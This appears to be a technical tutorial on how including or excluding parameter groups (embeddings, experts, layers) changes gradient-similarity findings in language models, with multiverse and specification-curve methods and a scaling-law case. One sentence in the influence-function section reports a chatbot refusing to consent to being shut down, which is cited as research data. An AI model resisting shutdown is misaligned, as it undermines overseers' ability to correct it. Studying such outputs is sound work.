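# How the choice of which parameters to include changes interpretability findings

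## The parts of a language model and how they enter a measurement

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and computes a score for each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Training improves these scores by adjusting numbers called parameters, or weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Some of their methods inspect the weights directly, and others calculate how the outputs would change if the weights changed. Current models have billions of weights, so most studies use only some of them. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compare ways to reduce the computation that such calculations require. They observe that researchers often choose the subset of weights ad hoc and rarely justify the choice by systematic evaluation.

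The choice of parameters can matter because different parameters have different roles in the model. A parameter group is a set of weights that share one role, and a parameter subset is the set of groups an analyst includes in a calculation. One group can be tens of thousands of times larger than another, and how much a group contributes to a result often has little to do with its size.

### The parameter groups of a transformer

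Most language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token of the text in the embedding table, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The rest of the network operates on these rows as vectors. At the end, the unembedding, a matrix of the same size, turns the final vector into one score per token. Some models use a single matrix for both jobs, which is called weight tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which proposes a more compact substitute for the embedding table, lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that do not. Tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices hold 73.4% of the parameters of Pythia-70M, a small research model, but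 only 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model of the same family.

A stack of layers sits between the input and output tables, and each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text and has four matrices. The query and key matrices, Q and K, together determine how much one position takes from another. The value matrix, V, determines what it takes, and the output matrix, O, writes the result back into the position's vector. The MLP then processes each position separately, in most recent models through three matrices named gate, up and down. Normalisation weights, one per dimension, also rescale the vector. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model that Hinterleitner and colleagues studied, each attention matrix has 4.2 million parameters, each MLP matrix has 16.8 million and the embedding table has 103 million. The model has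 16 layers, so its MLPs contain about two thirds of its parameters.

Many recent models replace some or all of the MLPs with a mixture of experts. An expert is one of several parallel MLPs in a layer, and a small matrix called the router scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give the example of a layer with 128 experts of which each token uses four. Some designs add a shared expert that every token uses. Such a model has two sizes, the total parameter count and the count active for one token, and a group's share depends heavily on which of the two serves as the denominator. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) gives a formula that counts every group in a set of small models. Worked through for its one-billion-parameter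 model, which has 27 experts in each of four layers and uses two per token, the formula yields these figures:

| Parameter group | Parameters | Share of total | Share of active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table and unembedding | 197.0 million | 19.5% | 65.1% |
| Attention matrices | 13.3 million | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| MLPs in ordinary layers | 35.4 million | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Experts | 764.4 million | 75.7% | 18.7% |
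| Routers | 83,000 | 0.008% | 0.03% |
| Normalisation weights | 15,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% |

The active column counts both vocabulary tables in full, following the paper's convention, although a single token reads only one row of the embedding table. Other developers count differently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion parameters, 29.83 billion of them in experts, and gives its active size as 3.31 billion without the input embeddings and 3.75 billion with them.

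Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, can add one more group. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and train small matrices beside them. Where a layer used to compute W₀x from its input x, it now computes

y = W₀x + BAx

and training changes only A and B. If W₀ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns and the adapter has rank 8, A and B together hold 32,768 numbers against 4.2 million in W₀. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

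### Reading weights and reading gradients

Weight-based methods compare a model's trained matrices, split them into pieces or delete parts of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the matrices into subcomponents, labels each one, and then ablates some of them (switches them off) to see what the model loses. In one case the model gave a probability of 0.547 to the character ">". Ablating all but one of the output subcomponents in the third layer's attention lowered that only to 0.498, which makes the layer look unimportant. But ablating the remaining subcomponent, which acts roughly as a constant offset, essentially destroyed performance. The paper attributes this to the subcomponent's role in setting the typical size of activations, not to any sophisticated computation. Whether the layer looks important therefore depends on whether the ablation includes this one piece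 of one matrix.

Gradient-based methods start from the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted a given text. The gradient of the loss is a vector of derivatives, one per parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would change if only that parameter moved slightly. A gradient computed on a single example is called a per-example gradient. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used such gradients to estimate which training passages had most influenced a given output. For one test output, a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down, the top passages in a model with 810 million parameters shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer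 pleads with its crew to stay.

This kind of work relies on the dot product of two gradients, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, derives what this product measures. Let g be the gradient on one example and h the gradient on another. A plain training step on the first example moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on the second example by −η⟨g, h⟩, where ⟨g, h⟩ is the dot product. A positive dot product therefore means that learning from one example should help with the other, and a negative one means that it should hurt.

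Researchers often divide the dot product by the norms, or lengths, of the two gradients. This gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the gradients' directions. Xia and colleagues do this because gradient norms tend to shrink as an example's answer gets longer, so raw dot products favoured short examples and led to worse selections.

### How a similarity divides among the groups

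A dot product is a sum over parameters, and one can carry out the sum one group at a time. If g_b and h_b are the parts of the two gradients that belong to group b, then

⟨g, h⟩ = Σ_b ⟨g_b, h_b⟩

The cosine does not add up so directly, because its denominator contains the norms of the whole gradients. Writing each group's dot product as its norms times its own cosine gives

cos(g, h) = Σ_b w_b cos(g_b, h_b), with w_b = ‖g_b‖‖h_b‖ / (‖g‖‖h‖)

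The full cosine is therefore a weighted sum of the group cosines. The weights add up to 1 if both gradients spread their length over the groups in the same proportions, and to less than 1 otherwise. The formula does not include the number of parameters in a group.

Suppose a model's parameters are divided into two groups, the embeddings and everything else. In the embeddings, the two gradients each have norm 3 and their cosine is 0.5. In the rest of the model, they each have norm 4 and their cosine is −0.1. Squared norms add across groups, so each full gradient has norm √(9 + 16) = 5.

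| Group | Norms | Cosine | Dot product | Weight | Contribution to full cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 3 and 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9/25 = 0.36 | +0.180 |
| Everything else | 4 and 4 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 16/25 = 0.64 | −0.064 |
| Whole model | 5 and 5 | +0.116 | 2.9 | 1 | +0.116 |

The two examples look mildly related when every parameter is included, with a cosine of 2.9/25 = +0.116, but mildly opposed without the embeddings, when the cosine is −0.1. If the separate cosines for the embeddings and the remaining parameters stay fixed, the embeddings need to hold only more than a sixth of the squared norm to make the overall cosine positive.

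Both cosines are correct, but they describe different training procedures. By the first-order formula, a training step that moves every weight lowers the loss on the second example by 2.9η, while a step that keeps the embeddings fixed raises it by 1.6η. A paper that computes only one of the cosines can mislead readers if it states its conclusion about "the gradient" or "the model".

The same algebra lets researchers check other choices of parameters with little computation. Hinterleitner and colleagues divided their model into 113 groups: seven matrices in each of 16 layers, plus the embedding table. For each pair of examples and each group, they stored the dot product between the two gradients and the dot product of each gradient with itself. From those numbers they could calculate the cosine for any combination of groups without computing another gradient. Grosse and colleagues' influence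 estimates are also a sum over layers, because their approximation treats the layers as independent.

### Why a group's size says little about its weight

A gradient's squared norm is the sum of its squared derivatives, so a few large derivatives can outweigh millions of small ones. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, measured an extreme case in a small news classifier. The network had 21,222 parameters outside its word embeddings, and 102 of them were biases, constants that a layer adds to its output. The biases' gradient norms, summed over the training data and scaled by the learning rate, came to 627,206, compared with 559,142 for the weights.

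The derivative for a weight contains the input that the weight multiplies, and in many networks that input is often zero. A bias doesn't multiply an input, so nearly every example contributes to its gradient. Most of those contributions cancelled, and over all of training the biases moved a total distance of 0.74, compared with 4.37 for the weights. A group of parameters can therefore supply more than half of the gradient norm while accounting for little of the learning.

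In large language models, the unembedding is more likely to play this role because no other layer comes between it and the loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Index SLM Technical Report* that the unembedding's gradient was an order of magnitude larger than any other layer's during training. Their model has 36 layers and 1.9 billion parameters outside the vocabulary tables. Its unembedding has 133 million parameters (65,029 tokens times a width of 2,048). If the gradient norm of each of the 36 layers were exactly a tenth of the unembedding's, the unembedding would account for 100/136, or 74%, of their combined squared norm.

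The measurement also depends on how the analyst treats the optimiser. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's gradients. Xia and colleagues therefore use Adam's update instead of the plain gradient for the training examples. Because the division evens out step sizes between parameters, it should bring a group's share of the measurement closer to its share of the parameters.

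The opposite case, a large group that contributes nothing, is just as common. A per-example gradient is exactly zero for any parameter the example did not use. This includes experts that received none of the example's tokens, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains, and most of an untied embedding table. The models in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and train on sequences of 2,048, so one sequence uses at most 1.6% of the table's rows.

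*BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant of LoRA, describes how LoRA adapters usually start, with small random numbers in matrix A and zeros in matrix B. The derivative of the loss with respect to A contains B as a factor, so the gradient for all of A is zero at the first step. A gradient-based measurement taken at that step would therefore reflect only B.

A group can also have large gradients on both examples and still add nothing to their dot product, if the two gradients are orthogonal within that group. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that high-resource and low-resource languages activate largely separate sets of experts, so the expert gradients for an English text and a Bengali text are likely to be orthogonal. Including such a group pulls the cosine similarity towards zero, because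 its gradients still add to the norms in the denominator.

### Common reasons for leaving groups out

Researchers most often leave parameters out to save memory. One gradient of the 1.2-billion-parameter model above takes 4.7 gigabytes, and a study may need thousands of them. Methods that correct for the curvature of the loss need even more memory. The one Grosse and colleagues used stores extra matrices for each layer. For an MLP matrix four times as wide as it is tall, these take up 5.25 times as much memory as the matrix itself. Grosse and colleagues included only the MLPs in their calculation because these hold most of the parameters and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. They add that this restriction probably misses some patterns of influence.

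Their method also illustrates a technical reason for leaving out normalisation weights. It derives from an approximation that relied on a layer's gradient being the product of the layer's input and a signal coming back from its output. Layers that multiply their input by a matrix have gradients of that form, or sums of such products. Normalisation weights do not, so a method built for linear layers will usually skip them.

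Another reason to leave out the embedding table is that a shared word can make unrelated examples look alike, since two gradients in an untied table overlap only in the rows of tokens that occur in both texts. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) leaves out both the embedding and unembedding tables to keep overlap between answer tokens from driving its similarities. The opposite choice is also reasonable. Yeh and colleagues built an influence method on the word embeddings alone, arguing that the gradient for a word also reflects its context because it passes through all the later layers.

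Weight tying complicates any rule for excluding the embeddings, because the same matrix also serves as the unembedding. Its gradient is the sum of one from its use at the input and another from its use at the output. When Lopardo and colleagues separated the two in a one-billion-parameter model, the output side accounted for about 70% of the gradient norm over the first thousand steps. An analyst who wants only the input side cannot recover it from the sum and may prefer to drop the matrix, but that removes the unembedding as well. In the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model ties its embedding and unembedding, while the 8-billion-parameter model does not. Excluding the embeddings therefore removes every vocabulary parameter from the smaller model and may leave half of them in the larger.

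Sometimes the training method determines which parameters can be included. Xia and colleagues trained through LoRA adapters, so their gradients covered only the adapter matrices, which were less than 2% of the size of the 7-billion-parameter model. They took the gradients after a short warm-up run, when the adapter matrix B was no longer zero, and compressed each one to 8,192 numbers. The comparison excluded the embeddings, the normalisation weights and the original attention and MLP matrices, which were all frozen.

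## Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Two researchers can exclude different parameters, both for good reasons, and reach different results. Social scientists have dealt with the same problem for longer, when choosing which participants to exclude and which regression to run. Their methods for measuring how much a finding depends on such choices need only a few changes to apply to choices about parameters, such as whether to include embeddings or experts.

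### Forking paths

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices an analyst can make between collecting data and reporting a result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed that this freedom greatly increases the rate of false positives, or findings of effects that do not exist, even when researchers keep to the usual 5% significance threshold. Their simulations, as quoted in PSU Psychology's *Questionable research practices*, drew random numbers that contained no effect, varied the outcome measure, sample size, control variables and experimental conditions, and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant. A single test of a non-existent effect gives a false positive 5% of the time, but ten independent tests have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of giving at least one.

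A researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, pointed out that analysts often choose a sensible analysis after looking at the data, and would have chosen another if the data had looked different. The 5% threshold then no longer guarantees a 5% false-positive rate, even if the researcher stated the hypothesis in advance. For example, someone who drops the embedding table because the most similar training examples merely share words with the test example might have kept it if those matches had looked meaningful. Dropping it may be right, but readers see only the analysis that the researcher ran. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman stress that "forking paths" describes ordinary research, including their own, and does not accuse anyone of misconduct.

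Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which the researcher lists the reasonable options for each decision, runs every combination and reports all the results. They applied it to two studies by another team, which had reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle made single women less religious and women in relationships more religious. Steegen and colleagues identified five decisions in preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, and took many of the alternatives from the original team's other papers. For the first study, this gave 180 combinations, 60 of which were inconsistent. The original analysis had found p = 0.012, but only 7 of the remaining 120 combinations gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations did.

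Steegen and colleagues also looked for the choices that changed the results. One survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. In the second study's results on social attitudes, counting these women as single nearly always gave a significant effect, and counting them as in a relationship nearly always removed it. A clearer question would have cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 combinations, which Steegen and colleagues call deflating the multiverse. Pre-registration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, does not deflate the multiverse, because it fixes one analysis without showing what the others would find.

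### The specification curve

A specification is one complete combination of analytic choices. In *Specification Curve* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson turned the idea of running every specification into a three-step procedure. They published a revised version as *Specification curve analysis* (2020).

The procedure begins with a list of every specification that fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not repeat another. The main example was a much-disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The 1,728 specifications differed in the storms included, the measure of a name's femininity, the control variables, the type of regression and the form in which femininity entered it.

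The next step is to plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks beneath each one showing the choices that produced it. The hurricane estimates ran from 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths for a feminine name. Nearly all were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant. A negative estimate required an unusual combination of choices, including leaving out the year and using the logarithm of the damage. Critics had published four letters, each arguing for different specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues remarked that the journal could have printed nearly 1,700 such letters based on nonsignificant estimates, and 37 replies based on significant ones.

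The last step is a joint test of whether the whole set of results would be surprising if there were no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves everything else in the data intact. They ran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with a result at least as extreme as the real one. They ran the same test on two findings from an experiment in which researchers sent fictitious CVs to employers, with 90 specifications for each finding.

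| Finding | Median effect | Results with the predicted sign | Of these, significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 (p < 0.002) |
| Those applicants gain less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 (p = 0.162) |

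They judged the callback finding robust, the CV-quality finding weak and the hurricane finding not robust at all. The column of signs shows that agreement on direction can be weak evidence, even though counting signs is the most natural way to summarize a multiverse. Almost 99% of the hurricane specifications agreed on the direction, but about one shuffled dataset in six showed at least that much agreement. Even when 90 out of 90 specifications agreed, p was 0.125. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, so this means that about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also gave 90 estimates with one sign. Specifications that share most of their data and method tend to agree whether or not the effect exists.

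The joint test also gives some protection against flawed specifications. In a simulation for the 2020 version, Simonsohn and colleagues ran a regression whose assumptions were violated on each of five proxies for a variable that had no effect. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test, which compared the real results with resampled data instead of using the regression's p-values, kept the false positive rate at or just above 5%.

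### What other analysts would have done

A multiverse contains only the options its creators thought of. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, instead asked other researchers to analyse the data as they saw fit. They drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, chose one claim from each, and gave the claim and the data to at least five analysts. The 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

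Only 34% of the reanalyses whose effect sizes could be compared came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% came within 0.20. About 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite, so effect sizes changed much more often than conclusions did. Still, every analyst reached the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

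Inexperience does not seem to explain the disagreement, since analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no closer to the original results. Larger samples did not reduce the disagreement either. The type of study did matter, with nearly half of the claims from experiments holding up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational data. These figures may overstate how robust the literature is, because Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose published numbers they could not reproduce, and the analysts had access to the original papers, which may have influenced their choices. On the other hand, some analysts may have wanted to find a different result.

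Analyses that use machine learning probably leave more room for disagreement. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue this for computational social science, where researchers must choose models and settings as well as statistical tests. But having more choices does not always reverse a finding. The team used 144 combinations of choices to reanalyse a study of how trade with China relates to news coverage of China. Every central estimate was positive, as in the original, although some of the uncertainty intervals included zero.

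### A grid of parameter subsets

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether arithmetic problems affect a language model's weights more like computer code or more like news articles. The researcher computes a per-example gradient for each text, takes the average similarity between arithmetic and code, and subtracts the average similarity between arithmetic and news. A positive result means that arithmetic is closer to code. The model is a mixture of experts with one shared expert in each layer, and it uses a single matrix as both embedding and unembedding. Four choices remain:

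| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | In, out |
| Experts | All, shared only, none |
| Layers | All, middle only |
| Similarity measure | Cosine, dot product |

This makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. For the dot product, each result is a sum of contributions from parameter groups, because averaging and subtracting preserve sums. Say that the embedding matrix contributes +5.0 and the other groups contribute as follows:

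| Group | Middle layers | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, router and normalisation weights | −2.0 | +3.0 |
| Shared experts | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| All other experts | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Adding up the groups that each specification includes gives all twelve dot-product results:

| Embeddings | Experts | All layers | Middle layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | All | +8.5 | +4.0 |
| In | Shared only | +7.5 | +3.5 |
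| In | None | +6.0 | +3.0 |
| Out | All | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| Out | Shared only | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Out | None | +1.0 | −2.0 |

If the twelve cosine results have the same signs as the other twelve, 18 of the 24 results are positive and 6 are negative. Arithmetic is then closer to code unless the analysis both leaves out the embeddings and keeps only the middle layers. The choice of experts and the choice of similarity measure never change the sign. The 75% share of positive results depends on which options the researcher listed, so it isn't the probability that arithmetic is closer to code. Adding a third layer option, such as "late layers only", would change the share without any change in the model.

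Some of these combinations may not belong in the grid. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, advises researchers to judge whole combinations, since two options that are reasonable separately may not be reasonable together. A researcher who keeps only the middle layers usually wants to avoid the parts of the model closest to the input and output tokens, so adding the embedding matrix makes little sense. Without the six specifications that do this, 12 results are positive and 6 are negative. The share of positive results falls to 67%, but the sign now depends only on the choice of layers, with positive results for all layers and negative results for the middle layers alone.

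If the six negative results had followed no such pattern, the better interpretation would be that the contributions from different groups nearly cancel and the data do not determine the direction.

### Testing the 24 results together

The 24 results are far from independent. The twelve dot-product results are all sums of the same seven numbers, and six of them include the embedding matrix's +5.0. The cosine results add even less information about signs. For a single pair of gradients, the cosine always has the same sign as the dot product, because it is the dot product divided by positive lengths. Their signs can differ only after averaging over many pairs, when the dot product gives more weight to examples with large gradients. If each result were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of 18 or more positives would be 1.1% if all 24 were independent, but 5/16, or 31%, if they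 formed four independent blocks of six and all six results in a block always had the same sign.

Shuffling the labels gives a better comparison. The researcher keeps the arithmetic problems as they are, reassigns the labels "code" and "news" at random among the other texts, and recalculates all 24 results. After several hundred repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which at least 18 results have the same sign. Each shuffle uses the same 24 specifications, so it reproduces their dependence on one another. Shuffling doesn't change the gradients, so the researcher can reuse dot products stored group by group, as Hinterleitner and colleagues stored theirs, and each shuffle takes little computation. The median result can serve as a second test, but only if the researcher treats cosines and dot products separately, because their scales differ.

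The shuffle assumes that, if there were no effect, any text could equally well have had either label. Several excerpts from one article would break this assumption unless the researcher shuffles them as a unit. The researcher also can't tell from a small p-value why code and news differ. If the code samples are shorter, their gradients will tend to be larger, which alone could make the dot products differ.

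To test whether the results depend on training, the researcher can keep the texts and their labels but replace the trained model with randomly initialised copies of the same architecture, and compute the 24 results for each copy. An untrained model has learned nothing about arithmetic or code, but two texts that share digits and brackets will still have overlapping gradients in the embedding matrix. If the untrained models give the same pattern of 18 and 6, the pattern probably comes from shared tokens and the architecture. If they do not, training contributed to the pattern. This comparison is looser than the shuffle and does not give an exact p-value, because trained and untrained models differ in many ways besides the one of interest, such as the size of their gradients. It also requires computing new gradients for every copy.

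### Whether the alternatives are really equivalent

All of this treats the 24 specifications as equally good attempts at the same question. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers rarely check whether this is true, and that a multiverse can hide a real effect among poor alternatives. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one of the 32 specifications (3%) is fully justified. With three options each, the figure drops to 0.4%. A median over all the specifications would mostly describe bad analyses, but it would look authoritative because there are so many of them.

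They distinguish three ways in which alternatives can fail to be equivalent:

- Some options measure the same thing less well. One multiverse analysis of teenagers' well-being included more than 15,000 measures made from single questions or partial sets of questions. For one questionnaire with 25 questions, Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single question has a reliability of 0.14, compared with about 0.80 for the whole.
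- Some options change the effect under study. Adding a control variable to a regression can add or remove bias, depending on what causes what. Simonsohn and colleagues themselves came to hold that analyses with and without a set of control variables answer different questions, although their hurricane example varied the controls.
- Some options give less precise estimates or have less power to detect an effect.

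Parameter subsets can fail in each of these ways. Adding experts that the two texts do not share can pull a cosine towards zero. A small subset may give a noisy estimate of a similarity that would be clear using all the parameters. Most seriously, changing the subset often changes the question being asked. Dot products with and without the embeddings describe different training procedures, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

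Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions into three types. In a Type E decision, the researcher has good reason to think the options are equivalent, so a multiverse can vary them freely. In a Type N decision, the options are not equivalent and some are better justified, so the researcher should use those. In a Type U decision, it is uncertain whether the options are equivalent. A multiverse is still useful for exploration in this case, but researchers should put little trust in its summary statistics.

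The decision to leave out the embeddings can be Type N or Type U, depending on what the researcher wants to claim. The embeddings should be included if the claim is about the effect of ordinary training on every weight, and excluded if the training froze them, as training through adapters usually does. Both are Type N decisions. The decision is harder to classify when the claim is that the model processes arithmetic and code in similar ways, especially if the model uses weight tying. Kim and colleagues' concern about shared tokens is a reason to exclude the embeddings, but Yeh and colleagues' argument about context is a reason to include them. The decision is Type U until someone shows which consideration matters more for the model being studied.

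The choice between including and excluding the embeddings is probably not Type E for any purpose. Better candidates for Type E are the exact boundaries of the "middle" layers and the random seed used to compress the gradients.

In the example above, suppose the researcher can justify leaving out the embeddings and all the experts, keeping the middle layers and using the cosine. The answer is then a single negative result, and the 18 positive ones are irrelevant. This is a strong objection to counting how many results are positive or negative, but a weaker objection to computing them all. Steegen and colleagues had already accepted that the options in a multiverse need not be interchangeable. They wanted researchers to include every plausible option so that readers could argue about which to prefer, and agreed that variation is uninformative where one option is clearly right. Jessica Hullman,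 in *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), adds that a multiverse may deliberately mix different questions if its purpose is to criticise a vague claim. A paper makes a vague claim if it reports how similar two gradients are without naming the parameters, and a grid with both positive and negative results is a fair way to show this.

### Reading the estimates or the specifications

Researchers also disagree about what a finished multiverse is for. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe an estimate-centric position, which treats the distribution of results as meaningful regardless of which choices produced each one. They hold the specification-centric position, that a result can be interpreted only together with the choices that produced it. They cite a review in which about a quarter of published multiverse analyses took the estimate-centric approach.

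A 2025 study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, with 3.6 billion specifications, concluded from counts of significant results that findings in political science lack robustness. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified and that some violated regression assumptions. The estimates became more stable once most of these specifications were removed. In their response, Ganslmeier and Vlandas emphasised that their method lets researchers see which decisions matter most, a view much closer to the specification-centric position.

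Joint inference over a specification curve treats the set of results as evidence about one effect, whereas Steegen and colleagues wrote that a multiverse analysis yields no single value for the strength of the evidence, although they suggested averaging the p-values as a possible summary. Hullman argues that a multiverse fails as a tool for inference when its analyses do not estimate the same quantity, and that being the most frequent result does not make a result the most likely to be correct. Analyses of different parameter subsets often do estimate different quantities, which favours reading the individual specifications over testing them jointly. A joint test is still useful for options that the researcher has reason to consider equivalent, such as several reasonable definitions of the middle layers.

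The choice of plot can affect what readers conclude. A density plot shows how often each value occurred but not which choices produced it, so readers can easily mistake frequency for probability. A specification curve shows the choices, but Linde, Sun and Chan find it hard to match estimates to specifications even with 144 specifications. They propose a decision tree that splits the results by the most influential choices and prunes the rest. For the 24 results above, the tree would need only two splits, one on whether the embeddings are included and one on whether the results cover all layers or only the middle ones. The results are negative when the embeddings are excluded and only the middle layers are covered, and positive otherwise.

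No plot can correct for a biased selection of specifications. Linde and colleagues point out in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that choosing which combinations to run is one more researcher degree of freedom, especially when researchers can only compute a few, and they recommend pre-registering the selection. Interpretability researchers have already done this for a large grid of settings in circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. Hullman notes that an AI agent can now build a multiverse from a published paper with very little effort, so the difficult part is choosing what to include.

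## Counting parameters with and without embeddings in scaling laws

This case is about predicting a model's loss, not interpretability. It is relevant because researchers have measured with unusual precision how excluding embeddings from the parameter count changed a conclusion.

AI developers fit formulas called scaling laws to many smaller training runs and use them to plan large ones. Among other things, the formulas help them divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget of C operations, a larger model has to train on less text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022)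 estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. This second result is known as Chinchilla, after the model trained to test it.

### What the exponents mean for a budget

Compute is proportional to N times D, so the exponents for model size and amount of text add up to 1. For example, the amount of text grows as C^0.27 if model size grows as C^0.73, and as C^0.50 if model size also grows as C^0.50.

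| Increase in compute | Quantity | Exponent 0.73 | Exponent 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Model size | 10^0.73 = 5.4 times | 10^0.50 = 3.2 times |
| 10 times | Text | 10^0.27 = 1.9 times | 10^0.50 = 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | Model size | 155 times | 32 times |
| 1,000 times | Text | 6.5 times | 32 times |

With the higher exponent, most of each tenfold increase in compute goes into a larger model, and after three such increases the training text per parameter has fallen by a factor of 24. That ratio stays constant with the lower exponent.

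Developers acted on the higher exponent. Several of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 had between 175 and 530 billion parameters but trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the compute budget of one of these, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. This showed which advice worked better, but not why the estimates differed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and which developers usually lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on one fixed schedule, whatever the length of the run. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and neither found that it accounted for much of the difference.

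### How leaving out the embeddings bends the curve

Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from both the parameter count N and the compute C, because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) argue that excluding embeddings, combined with using such small models, caused most of the discrepancy between the two scaling laws.

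Their argument starts from how the parameter groups grow. A transformer with l layers of width d has about 12ld² parameters outside the embeddings. If designers keep width and depth in proportion, l grows with d, so N grows with d³. The embedding table has d numbers per token, so for a given vocabulary it grows only with d, which is to say with the cube root of N. This gives

total parameters = N + ωN^(1/3)

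where N now counts only the non-embedding parameters and ω depends on the vocabulary size and the ratio of width to depth. Fitting the relation to the Chinchilla models gave ω = 47,491. When Pearce and Song let the data choose the exponent, it came out at 0.34, very close to a third. The embeddings make up half of the total when N = ωN^(1/3), so N^(2/3) = ω and N = ω^(3/2), or about 10.3 million.

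The next ingredient is Chinchilla's formula for the loss,

L = E + A/(total parameters)^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms are the errors from having too small a model and too little text. Choosing the model size that minimises L at a fixed budget gives an exponent of β/(α + β). A smaller α means a larger exponent. This may look backwards, but if the loss responds only weakly to size, size has to grow faster to keep the two errors in balance.

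Among very small models, nearly all parameters are embeddings, so the total is roughly ωN^(1/3) and the size term falls as N^(−α/3). Counted without embeddings, size seems to have a third of its real effect, and the exponent becomes β/(α/3 + β). With α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, it rises from 0.51 to 0.76. Between the two extremes it goes higher still, because the embeddings' share is shrinking and each further non-embedding parameter does more to enlarge the total. Pearce and Song derive a formula for the exponent at any given size, which yields these values:

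| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding parameters | Embeddings' share of total | Exponent at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 790 | 439,000 | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 2.2 million | 95.7% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 82.6% | 0.96 |
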